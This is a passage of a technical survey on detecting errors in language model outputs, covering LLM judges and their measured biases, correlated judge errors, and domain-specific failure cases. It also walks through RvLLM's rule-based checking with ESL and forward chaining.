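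Small checkers also do worse on some newer tests. On the benchmark in *InFi-Check* (2026), the same MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 89.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general-purpose model. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require combining several facts.

Balanced accuracy can hide large differences in the kind of mistake a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson ran their system and its three component models on the same 2,992 claims. Two of the components are decision models, a type released in 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The third is a general-purpose language model.

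| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

The four scores are within about two points of one another, but the decision models miss roughly a third of the unsupported claims, while the general-purpose model misses about a fifth. Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern on 495 claims. The decision model Jev scored 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, a statistical tie, but Jev wrongly approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra 14.1%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra $8.93, so a monitor's operator has to weigh Jev's higher rate of wrong approvals against a price 187 times lower.

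### A language model as judge

A general-purpose model used in this way is called a judge. A program gives it the answer, usually with the question and instructions. The judge returns a verdict, a numerical score or a choice between two answers, often with an explanation.

Giving a judge the source document affects its accuracy more than the choice of model does. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used LLM-AggreFact to test three judges, the most expensive costing at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document, little better than guessing, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

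In one of their examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a model replied that the retrieved passages did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three runs. When the researchers also supplied the passages, the judge flagged the answer, because one passage gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Giving the judge more material does not always help it find errors or avoid false complaints. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. For news summaries, providing the article reduced false complaints, but adding a correct reference summary next to it undid most of that benefit. A good summary can differ from the reference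 in many ways, so a judge may mistake a difference for an error.

The checker also doesn't have to be a large model. Kumar and colleagues used a small entailment model to link each claim to its evidence. In text that stayed close to its source, the small model found 92.7% of the errors, while the language model judge found 91.5% and raised more false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased heavily, however, the small model's balanced accuracy was only 52.2%.

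### Agreement with people and measured biases

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. The share of matching verdicts can mislead when one verdict is much more common. Suppose a judge and a person each approve 90% of answers. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 91% of the answers, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

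In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, choosing between two answers or declaring a tie. The best setup matched the human choice 71.0% of the time, with a κ of 0.549. Soumik also built pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should rate as equal. The bias score was the share of these pairs in which the judge chose one kind of answer minus the share in which it chose the other.

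Formatting had the largest effect. When two answers had the same content but one used headings and lists, the bias toward the formatted version ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readability doesn't fully explain this bias, because on a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference for longer answers ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favored shorter ones. The order of the answers, a well-known problem in earlier models, had almost no effect.

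Judges can also favor their own writing, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes as especially worrying for evaluation. These studies mostly measure preferences between answers. A monitor that approves or rejects a single answer may be less sensitive to style, but it can make other mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that judges checking answers against written criteria commonly accept partial evidence as complete or add requirements that the criteria do not contain. Cherif found that a judge and a retrieval-based checker both tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones when the answers came from very small models.

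A judge can abstain when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again, and it can still abstain. This reduces errors caused by missing knowledge, but not errors the judge makes confidently.

### When judge and target make the same mistakes

A judge is most useful when it gets right what the target model gets wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a target model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge approves 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 82% of the approved answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the judge shares most of the target's mistakes, and approves the same 54 correct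 answers but 32 of the wrong ones, the gain shrinks to 3 points.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a judge in a different family. The more alike two models' answers were, the smaller the gain. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to approve their own or their family's wrong answers. The gains may be small partly because recent reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

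A judge from another company can still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models in general. A judge that shares a model's mistake will approve the wrong answer, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

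Newer judges also tend to make the same errors as each other. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. In the cases where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have matched. Some of this overlap may reflect a difference in standards between the models and the human raters, because most of the criteria used graded scales and the raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

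Checks against documents leave less room for such differences, but the judges' errors still overlap. In Do Rosario and Atef's test of 495 claims, Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 15.2%, which suggests that they complement each other. However, the reported figures imply that both were wrong on 66 claims, about three times the 22 expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 66 claims are probably mislabeled, which would make both judges look wrong when they were right.

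*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, however, found that strong judges with similar scores made quite different errors. GPT-5.4, for example, was strict on programming tasks but lenient on research tasks. Tan and colleagues also found that one model seldom repeated another's consistent errors, though their questions allowed free-form answers, which can be wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice answers. A judge from a different model family is therefore worth having, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

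### Cross-examination

Another method uses one model to generate questions for a second model, then checks the second model's answers for contradictions. *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) applies this method to factual errors. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) starts with the target model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its explanation of that answer. It extracts triplets of subject, relation and object from the question and the explanation, looks for patterns in them, and generates yes-or-no questions, each with the reply that would be consistent with the explanation. A program then compares the target model's actual replies with the expected ones.

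For the Suez answer, the examiner might generate the question "Did Egypt nationalize the canal before 1960?" Since the model gave 1965 as the date, it should answer no. If it answers yes, it contradicts its earlier answer, and the monitor can raise an alarm without consulting any document. As with other consistency checks, a model that consistently gives 1965 will pass. The examiner can also get the expected answer wrong and cause a false alarm.

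In a related method, Prover–Verifier Deliberation, one model challenges another's answer, and the system selects the answer if the challenger accepts it without revision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses this method in simulations. However, it cautions that researchers usually assess model-based checkers by their average performance, which can hide systematic errors.

### Verdicts without a record

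Most checkers return little more than a label. *SoK* argues that they should also supply a warrant, a separate record of what justifies the verdict that someone else can check. It would identify the document that decided the verdict and what would have to differ for the verdict to change. Without a warrant, a confident mistake looks the same as a correct verdict. Benchmarks score only the label, so they give developers little reason to provide warrants.

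A written explanation can sound reasonable without following from the evidence, so it is not enough to verify an answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether models' justifications helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models, greater size and further training made the answers more accurate but did not make the errors easier to spot. Rephrasing the justifications helped only when the new version added relevant outside information.

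Some checkers record part of how they reach a verdict. Hobbs and Hinson's system stores each model's answer about each part of a claim, so a reviewer can trace which answers led to the verdict. The reviewer still has to trust that the models read the passages correctly. *SoK* describes a stricter approach, ProoFVer, which turns a claim into its evidence through a series of small, labeled changes in wording. It then applies fixed rules to those labels alone to compute the verdict, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Such methods work only for restricted types of claims.

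## Why general-purpose detectors miss domain-specific errors

A general-purpose detector checks for signs of error that could appear in any subject, such as model uncertainty, conflicting answers, or claims that a document does not support. In law, medicine and finance, an answer can be wrong without showing any of these signs. The four main causes are that the rule that decides the case appears in neither the input nor the detector, that a wrong answer looks just like a right one, that the detector has not learned the field's language and reasoning, and that a search returns the wrong passage.

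### A rule that the detector never receives

Suppose a customer with £100,000 in a British bank asks a chatbot how much the UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) would repay if the bank failed. The chatbot answers £85,000. That was correct through November 30, 2025, but became wrong the next day, when the limit rose to £120,000. The Bank of England's *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025) had announced the change. According to the FSCS, the limit had last changed in 2017.

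The model did not change overnight. Given the same question, it computes the same token probabilities and activations, and its sampled answers follow the same distribution. If ten samples all give £85,000, the semantic entropy is 0 on both days. More generally, a detector of this kind computes a score from the question q, the answer y and the model M, but the correct verdict also depends on R(t), the rule in force on day t:

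score = s(q, y, M)

correct verdict = v(q, y, R(t))

At any alarm threshold, the detector therefore either raises a false alarm on November 30 or misses the error on December 1. Over many such answers, half from each day, its AUROC would be 0.5, no matter how well it finds other errors.

A second model acting as judge has the same problem unless its training data or the documents it is given include the new limit. Adding the current date to the prompt helps only if the model has learned what changed on that date. A model whose training ended before the announcement on November 18, 2025 could not have learned the new limit from it.

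*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested how models handle such changes in German law. In one question, a landlord ends a lease and the tenant objects by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a signed letter, so the email would have been invalid. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough.

The test had 115 questions about amendments that came after the two models' training data ended. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, which a model could guess correctly about half the time, so the low scores suggest the models often applied the old rule. The instructions gave the models a sentence to use when they lacked information. Claude used it 22 times and ChatGPT never did. Prior and colleagues did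 not test any detectors on these answers.

It is less clear how often outdated rules cause errors. *norregel* (2026) tested models on dated figures in Norwegian law, such as percentages and sums of money. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were correct, and only 6.5% were outdated values. Most of its wrong answers were figures that had never applied.

A model can keep applying outdated law years after the law changed. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right on all 20 cases from two settled areas of Indian contract law, but on only seven of ten that involved a 2018 amendment and related rulings. Meta AI was right on five of those ten. The researchers suspect that older judgments outweigh the amendment in the models' training, but they could not inspect the models, and ten cases are too few to measure the gap precisely.

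### Errors that look like correct answers

In a specialist field, a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word or digit. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark built from such errors. GPT-4o rewrote correct answers in its own style, then changed one detail in each to create a false version. For example, one answer reports higher mortality in patients "with" head injuries, and the false version says "without". Since GPT-4o wrote both versions, a detector cannot separate them by style.

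The benchmark has 646 pairs of answers. The table gives macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same verdict scores 33.3.

| Detector | Evidence supplied | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 57.4 |
| Entailment classifier | Correct passage | 56.6 |
| People with biomedical training | Retrieved passage | 53.3 |
| Probe | Model activations | 36.8 |
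| BioMistral-7B, a medical model | None | 34.3 |

The human score comes from the majority vote of three people on 120 pairs. Kwok and colleagues sometimes call these people expert clinicians and sometimes say only that they had biomedical training. The three voters saw a short retrieved passage that may not have contained the changed fact, so their score does not measure how well a doctor with the full paper would do.

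The benchmark is also harder than a random sample of medical errors because Kwok and colleagues kept only the changes for which a judge model preferred the false version. Reviewers checked a sample against the full source documents and confirmed a factual error in 86% of the supposedly false answers. The rest contained unsupported additions.

In finance, a plausible error is often a well-formed but invented figure. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sorted such errors by what a program needs to find them. They compared summaries of financial texts written by Mistral-7B, a small open model, with summaries by two versions they had trained further, one on examples of financial writing and the other on both those examples and financial questions and arithmetic. The table shows the share of 240 summaries in which their program found each kind of error.

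| Kind of error | Example | What the program needs | Original model | Trained on writing | Trained on writing, questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | A search for amounts with a currency | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert, explicit | "3.3 billion" | A search for all numbers and a comparison with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert, implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | An analysis of meaning | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

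The trained models had memorized typical figures and inserted them regardless of the source. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the version with arithmetic training. A figure this common could easily recur in every sample, so checking whether the samples agree might miss the error.

Comparing the summary with its source would expose the invented figure, but even a simple comparison can flag correct text as wrong. Li and Liu attribute most of the original model's apparent errors to their own program, which flagged faithful paraphrases and figures the model had copied correctly from company filings. They did not test any general-purpose detectors, so their three levels describe what a check requires, not how often existing detectors fail.

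Wrong figures are among the easiest errors to find when a detector has the source. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, generated nine types of error in answers about US company filings and had a language model check the answers. The table shows the share of errors the model missed for six of the nine types.

| Type of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory claim | 5.3% |
| Number | 6.8% |
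| Date or period | 11.1% |
| Name of a person, company or other entity | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Mistake in reasoning | 38.2% |

For most error types, the detector missed large changes to the correct answer more often than small ones. A plausible but wrong figure is therefore hard to detect mainly when the source is missing. The low miss rate for regulatory claims does not show that the detector would notice a breach of a regulation that the filing never mentions, because the test measured whether answers were faithful to the filing.

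Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions and raised its accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. However, the new version also compares each answer with the correct one, which a monitor would not have in real use. Because 89% of the test answers contained an error, a detector that always raised an alarm would have been 89% accurate.

### Unfamiliar terms and reasoning

A trained detector can fail on text that differs from its training examples. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier on 21,000 general examples. Its AUROC was 0.977 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.515 on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. The detector flagged nearly every SciFact claim, including the true ones.

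Medical language may explain only part of the drop. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in the general examples, and on question answering the classifier did almost as well without the source text. It may therefore have learned to recognize how ChatGPT invents answers, which would not help with claims that ChatGPT didn't write.

Signals inside the target model also transfer poorly between subjects. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the small units within its layers, could predict errors on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons work in other fields. They measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation a by the length of its output weight vector w:

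contribution = a × ‖w‖

For each field, researchers trained a classifier that selects a small set of neurons and predicts from their contributions whether the answer is wrong. They tested every classifier on every field. The experiments used five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six fields. The average AUROC was 0.783 when classifiers were tested on their own field and 0.563 when they were tested on other fields. The table gives the averages for four of the fields.

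| Trained on | Tested on general knowledge | Tested on law | Tested on finance | Tested on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 |

Classifiers trained on law questions and tested on science questions, or the reverse, did better than most cross-domain pairs, perhaps because both subjects require structured reasoning. Some other pairs did worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions.

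These results may overstate how much the subject matters, because the tasks also differ. In the legal test, a model identifies the holding of a court case. In the financial test, it judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and in the science test it answers school questions. A classifier may fail because the task has changed. Some comparisons also rest on as few as 26 answers. To isolate the effect of subject, researchers would have to keep the task the same across fields.

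In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that specialist terms cause difficulty. They built 808 test cases from conversations about Korean finance, half of them with an inserted error, and gave language models the retrieved passages to check against. Among Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones caught more of the wrong numbers and changed qualifiers but were barely better at catching misused financial terms.

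Unfamiliar text can also cause false alarms. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) ran two general-purpose detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for Indian consumer law. The detectors caught 97% and 98% of the errors, but only 31% and 28% of their alarms were correct. They flagged polite offers of help, questions to the user and common-sense remarks because none of these appeared in the legal documents.

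HalluDetect, Anaokar and colleagues' own detector, has a language model list possible errors, rate their severity from 1 to 5 and discard those rated below 4. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 94% of the errors, and 54% of its alarms were correct. The improvement came largely from ignoring harmless remarks, which requires little legal knowledge. The comparison may also favor HalluDetect, because the researchers used it to find possible errors when they labeled the test conversations.

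### The wrong passage

A detector can do worse with a wrong passage as evidence than with no evidence. Kwok and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B on the medical benchmark. Scores ranged from 68 to 91 with a correct passage and from 57 to 60 with none. With a deliberately wrong passage, both models scored lower than with none, and the lowest score was about 35, close to the 33.3 that a detector gets by giving every answer the same verdict.

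The researchers then had the monitor abstain when the question and the passage shared few distinctive words. In a test where half of the passages were wrong, this raised macro F1 from 61 to 74 on the cases the monitor still judged. The passage was correct in 99% of those cases but in only half of all cases, so the monitor must have left at least about half of all cases for people to review.

This filter worked well partly because the wrong passages were easy to recognize. Their average similarity to the question was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. But an outdated version of a law would pass the filter easily, since it shares most of its words with the current one. The test also does not show how often retrieval fails, because ordinary search on this collection almost always found the right passage.

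A legal search can also return the current law when an older version applies. In another question from Prior and colleagues, a German police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorize it. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment in August 2017 allowed police to order such tests without a judge's authorization.

On 113 questions that required an older version of a law, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome 50% of the time from memory and 47% with web search. It was right 73% of the time when a program extracted the date from the question and retrieved only the law in force on that date. These figures are for a model answering questions, but a monitor that searches for evidence also has to find the right version of the law.

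Retrieval failures also matter in real use. Cho and colleagues report on 224 confirmed errors from a Korean financial chatbot. In 29% of them, the chatbot answered even though the retrieved passages lacked the necessary information. Wrong numbers accounted for 10% of the errors, and misused financial terms accounted for 5%.

Incomplete evidence can mislead a judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced. Each judge received a question with a date, an answer that cited the old standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. In some tests, the judge also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force.

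With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup program would catch all 48. The researchers then deleted 24 of the replacements from the record, so it listed the standards they had replaced as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
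|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges gave the record more weight than the documents in front of them and approved nearly all of the missed citations without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not restore their performance. Warning three of the judges that the record might omit replacements did restore it, but also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of the 48 older standards that newer documents had updated but not replaced. It had objected to eight without any record and to none with the incomplete record alone. Shah and colleagues tested only one collection of documents, so the size of the effect may differ in law or medicine.

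### How far training, newer models and documents help

Training a detector on text from the relevant field can help it handle specialized language. PubMedBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical papers, reached an AUROC of 0.808 on SciFact after Chundru and Biswas trained it on 484 labeled examples. A general model trained on the same examples reached 0.582, which suggests that the biomedical pretraining mattered more than the labels. The test had only 106 claims, so both figures are imprecise.

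Cho and colleagues achieved a similar gain in Korean finance. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,624 conversations to recognize faithful answers, errors and refusals. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 90%, compared with 86% for GPT-5. The training and test documents came from different institutions, but the same automated process had inserted errors into both sets, so the model may have partly learned to recognize the kinds of errors that process makes. Specialist training does not always help, since BioMistral-7B did worse than general models on the medical benchmark.

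Newer models know more about specialist fields, which helps with unfamiliar terms and plausible errors. In a simpler test of only whether an answer contained an error, accuracy rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 83% for GPT-5, and today's models are stronger still. Progress on exact legal figures looks slower. *norregel* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of its questions correctly in one run, while the much newer Opus 5.5 got about half of its answers right in a separate run.

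Specialist training or a newer model solves the problem of changing rules only temporarily. A detector trained on British banking rules in mid-2025 would have learned the £85,000 limit. Retraining it after the change would correct that limit, but the next change would outdate it again.

Documents can supply both the current rule and the facts needed to expose a plausible error. Prior and colleagues tested two models on recent amendments to the law. With law retrieved by date, the models reached the right outcome on 83% to 87% of questions, up from 24% and 40%. However, they received full marks for reasoning on only about half of the questions, and for applying the right version of the law on 70% to 75%. A monitor that relies on documents therefore still depends on a model to find, read and apply the rule correctly each time. A rule-based monitor avoids part of this dependence by storing the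 rule as a formula written by experts, but someone must still update the formula when the limit changes from £85,000 to £120,000.

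## How RvLLM checks an output against expert rules

RvLLM is a rule-based monitor that Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. A language model called the perception agent extracts facts from a text. An ordinary program then applies the experts' rules to those facts and raises an alarm if it finds a contradiction. If it finds no contradiction but derives a new fact, it asks the target model about that fact.

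### Writing a rule in ESL

Experts write the rules in the Expert Specification Language (ESL), which Zhang and colleagues designed for people with little experience of programming or logic. An ESL specification has three parts. Variables stand for objects, such as people or numbers. Predicates are statements about those objects, each with a description in plain language. Rules connect the predicates with "if" and "then". Singapore's ban on chewing gum in the railway system needs one variable, two predicates and one rule:

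| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Variable | x |
| Predicate | ChewGum(x): person x consumes, or tries to consume, chewing gum or bubble gum |
| Predicate | InRailway(x): person x is somewhere on railway premises |
| Rule | InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x) |

The arrow ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so the rule means that if x is on railway premises, then x does not chew gum.

Much of the law's meaning is in the descriptions. The program treats ChewGum as only a name, so the perception agent has to decide whether, for example, unwrapping a piece of gum counts as trying to consume it. Although the formula is exact, applying it depends on how a language model interprets ordinary words.

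In standard predicate logic, the rule would begin with a quantifier, "for every x". ESL omits it because every ESL rule applies to all objects. The expert therefore has less notation to write, and the program can check the rule by substituting each object in the text for x. However, ESL can't directly state that something exists, which it would need to do to express a rule such as "every station must have at least one open exit".

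Predicates can also contain fixed values and functions. For example, IsGreater(Square(x), 0) states that the square of x is greater than 0.

### Alex on the train

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gum rule with a story. Alex is nervously chewing gum on a crowded train before an interview when the train jolts, and the gum flies out and lands on a stranger's shirt. The perception agent identifies two people and labels each statement about them True, False or Unknown.

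| Person | InRailway | ChewGum |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | True | True |
| Stranger | True | Unknown |

Substituting Alex into the rule gives "if Alex is on railway premises, then Alex does not chew gum". Alex is on the premises, so the rule implies that Alex does not chew gum. But Alex does chew gum in the story, so the program reports a contradiction. It finds none for the stranger, because the story contains nothing about whether the stranger chews gum.

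RvLLM treats the context and the target model's answer as a single text, and a contradiction can come from either or both. Here, both facts about Alex come from the story, so the contradiction shows that Alex broke the rule, not that the target model made a mistake. The model's answer is wrong only if it states that Alex complied.

### The open-world assumption

The value Unknown reflects the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be either true or false. Many databases instead use the closed-world assumption, under which a missing statement is treated as false. For example, if a timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., we assume there isn't one.

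The open-world assumption prevents some false alarms. Suppose another rule required everyone on a train to hold a ticket, and the story never mentions whether Alex has one. A closed-world program would conclude that Alex has no ticket and raise an alarm, while RvLLM draws no conclusion either way.

However, the same assumption can hide a violation when a rule has an exception. Suppose the gum rule exempted people with a medical permit:

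InRailway(x) ∧ ¬HasPermit(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Since the story does not mention a permit, ¬HasPermit(Alex) is Unknown, and RvLLM cannot apply the rule. It would therefore raise no alarm about Alex, even though few people have such a permit. A closed-world program would raise an alarm. Legal rules often have exceptions that ordinary descriptions of events omit, so experts must decide how to handle missing information when they write each rule.

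### Matching objects to variables

Once the perception agent has listed the objects, the program substitutes them for the variables in every possible combination. The gum rule has one variable and the story has two people, so there are two cases. A rule with three variables and a text with ten objects would give 10³, or 1,000, cases.

Sometimes the text supplies only part of what a rule needs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about multiplication:

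IsGreater(x, y) ∧ IsGreater(z, 0) ⇒ IsGreater(x·z, y·z)

The rule is that if x is greater than y and z is positive, then x times z is greater than y times z. For the model that wrongly ranked 15.12 above 15.2, the perception agent can set x to 15.12 and y to 15.2, but the conversation contains no number for z.

RvLLM has two settings for such cases. Level-1 interpretation applies a rule only when the text supplies everything in its "if" part, so it skips the multiplication rule and finds no inconsistency. Level-2 interpretation has the perception agent supply the missing object, choosing one that makes the condition true. Here it might choose 10, which is greater than 0. The rule then implies that 151.2 is greater than 152, which is false.

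Level-2 is safe for this rule because the rule holds for every positive number, so the agent can pick any of them. Level-2 would be riskier for a story. If a rule concerned a child and their guardian, but the text mentioned only the child, an invented guardian could lead to conclusions about someone who does not exist. Zhang and colleagues used Level-2 for comparing numbers and Level-1 for the railway rules and for checking solutions to inequalities.

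### Rewriting the rules

Many real rules are more complicated than the gum rule, with alternatives on either side of the arrow. RvLLM accepts any rule of the form

D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ … ∨ Dₘ ⇒ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or". Each D is a set of conditions that must all hold, and each C is a requirement that may offer several alternatives. The conditions and alternatives are literals, which are simple statements or their negations. Before applying such a rule, the program rewrites it as several rules, each with a single literal as its conclusion.

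The program first pairs every D with every C, which gives m × n rules of the form Dᵢ ⇒ Cⱼ. Together, these rules mean the same as the original. In an example from University of Maryland, Baltimore County lecture slides, "if x is married to y, then x loves y and knows y" becomes one rule that concludes "x loves y" and another that concludes "x knows y".

Some of the new rules may still have alternatives in their conclusion. If Cⱼ is l₁ ∨ l₂ ∨ … ∨ lₖ, the program replaces Dᵢ ⇒ Cⱼ with k rules, one for each alternative lₜ:

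Dᵢ ∧ (¬lₛ for every s ≠ t) ⇒ lₜ

In other words, if the conditions hold and all the other alternatives are false, the remaining one must be true.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the method on the formula

(a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ a₂ ⇒ (c₁ ∨ d₁) ∧ c₂

To give the letters a meaning, imagine a railway with this rule: a passenger who is a student (a₁) and carries student ID (b₁), or who is over 65 (a₂), pays by card (c₁) or by phone (d₁) and gets a discount (c₂). Pairing the two sets of conditions with the two requirements gives four rules:

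- a₁ ∧ b₁ ⇒ c₁ ∨ d₁
- a₁ ∧ b₁ ⇒ c₂
- a₂ ⇒ c₁ ∨ d₁
- a₂ ⇒ c₂

Two of these still have "or" in their conclusion, and each of them becomes two rules. The final set has six.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a₁ ∧ b₁ ∧ ¬c₁ ⇒ d₁ | A student with ID who does not pay by card pays by phone |
| a₁ ∧ b₁ ∧ ¬d₁ ⇒ c₁ | A student with ID who does not pay by phone pays by card |
| a₁ ∧ b₁ ⇒ c₂ | A student with ID gets a discount |
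| a₂ ∧ ¬c₁ ⇒ d₁ | A passenger over 65 who does not pay by card pays by phone |
| a₂ ∧ ¬d₁ ⇒ c₁ | A passenger over 65 who does not pay by phone pays by card |
| a₂ ⇒ c₂ | A passenger over 65 gets a discount |

The preprint has misprints in this example. It gives c₁ instead of c₂ as the conclusion about the student's discount, and it has "and" instead of an arrow in the rule about the older passenger's discount.

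In general, the number of rules is m times the total number of literals to the right of the arrow, here 2 × 3. Some of the rules are logically redundant. "A passenger over 65 who does not pay by card pays by phone" is equivalent to "a passenger over 65 who does not pay by phone pays by card", because both exclude only a passenger over 65 who pays by neither. The program needs both because it can apply a rule only from the conditions to the conclusion.

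### Forward chaining

The program now applies the rules by forward chaining, which means deriving every conclusion whose conditions hold, adding it to the known facts, and repeating. Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe the textbook version in lecture slides. In their example, the known facts are that someone is in first grade and is female. The first conclusion is that the person is a child, and the next is that she is a girl.

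The textbook version can derive only plain statements such as "x is a child". It could not derive "Alex does not chew gum", so Zhang and colleagues extended it to negated statements. Their program keeps one set of literals marked true and another of literals marked false, and works as follows:

1. It builds a graph with a node for each literal and a node for the "if" part of each rule. Arrows run from a rule's conditions to its "if" node, and from there to its conclusion.
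2. It marks literals true or false according to the extracted facts, and leaves unknown ones unmarked.
3. When all the conditions of a rule are in the true set, it adds the conclusion to the true set and the conclusion's opposite to the false set.
4. It stops when a literal is in both sets, which is a contradiction, or when no rule adds anything new.

For Alex, one application of the gum rule is enough.

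| Stage | Marked true | Marked false |
|---|---|---|
| After extraction | InRailway(Alex), ChewGum(Alex) | ¬ChewGum(Alex) |
| After the gum rule | InRailway(Alex), ChewGum(Alex), ¬ChewGum(Alex) | ¬ChewGum(Alex), ChewGum(Alex) |

Both ChewGum(Alex) and its negation are now in both sets, so the program reports a contradiction.

The procedure always ends, because the rules contain a finite number of literals and the program never removes a mark. Brachman and Levesque note that the textbook version can run in time proportional to the size of the rule set. They also point out that forward chaining does not work toward a particular goal, which is a drawback for someone who wants the answer to one question. This matters less for a monitor, which has to check for any contradiction, wherever it occurs.

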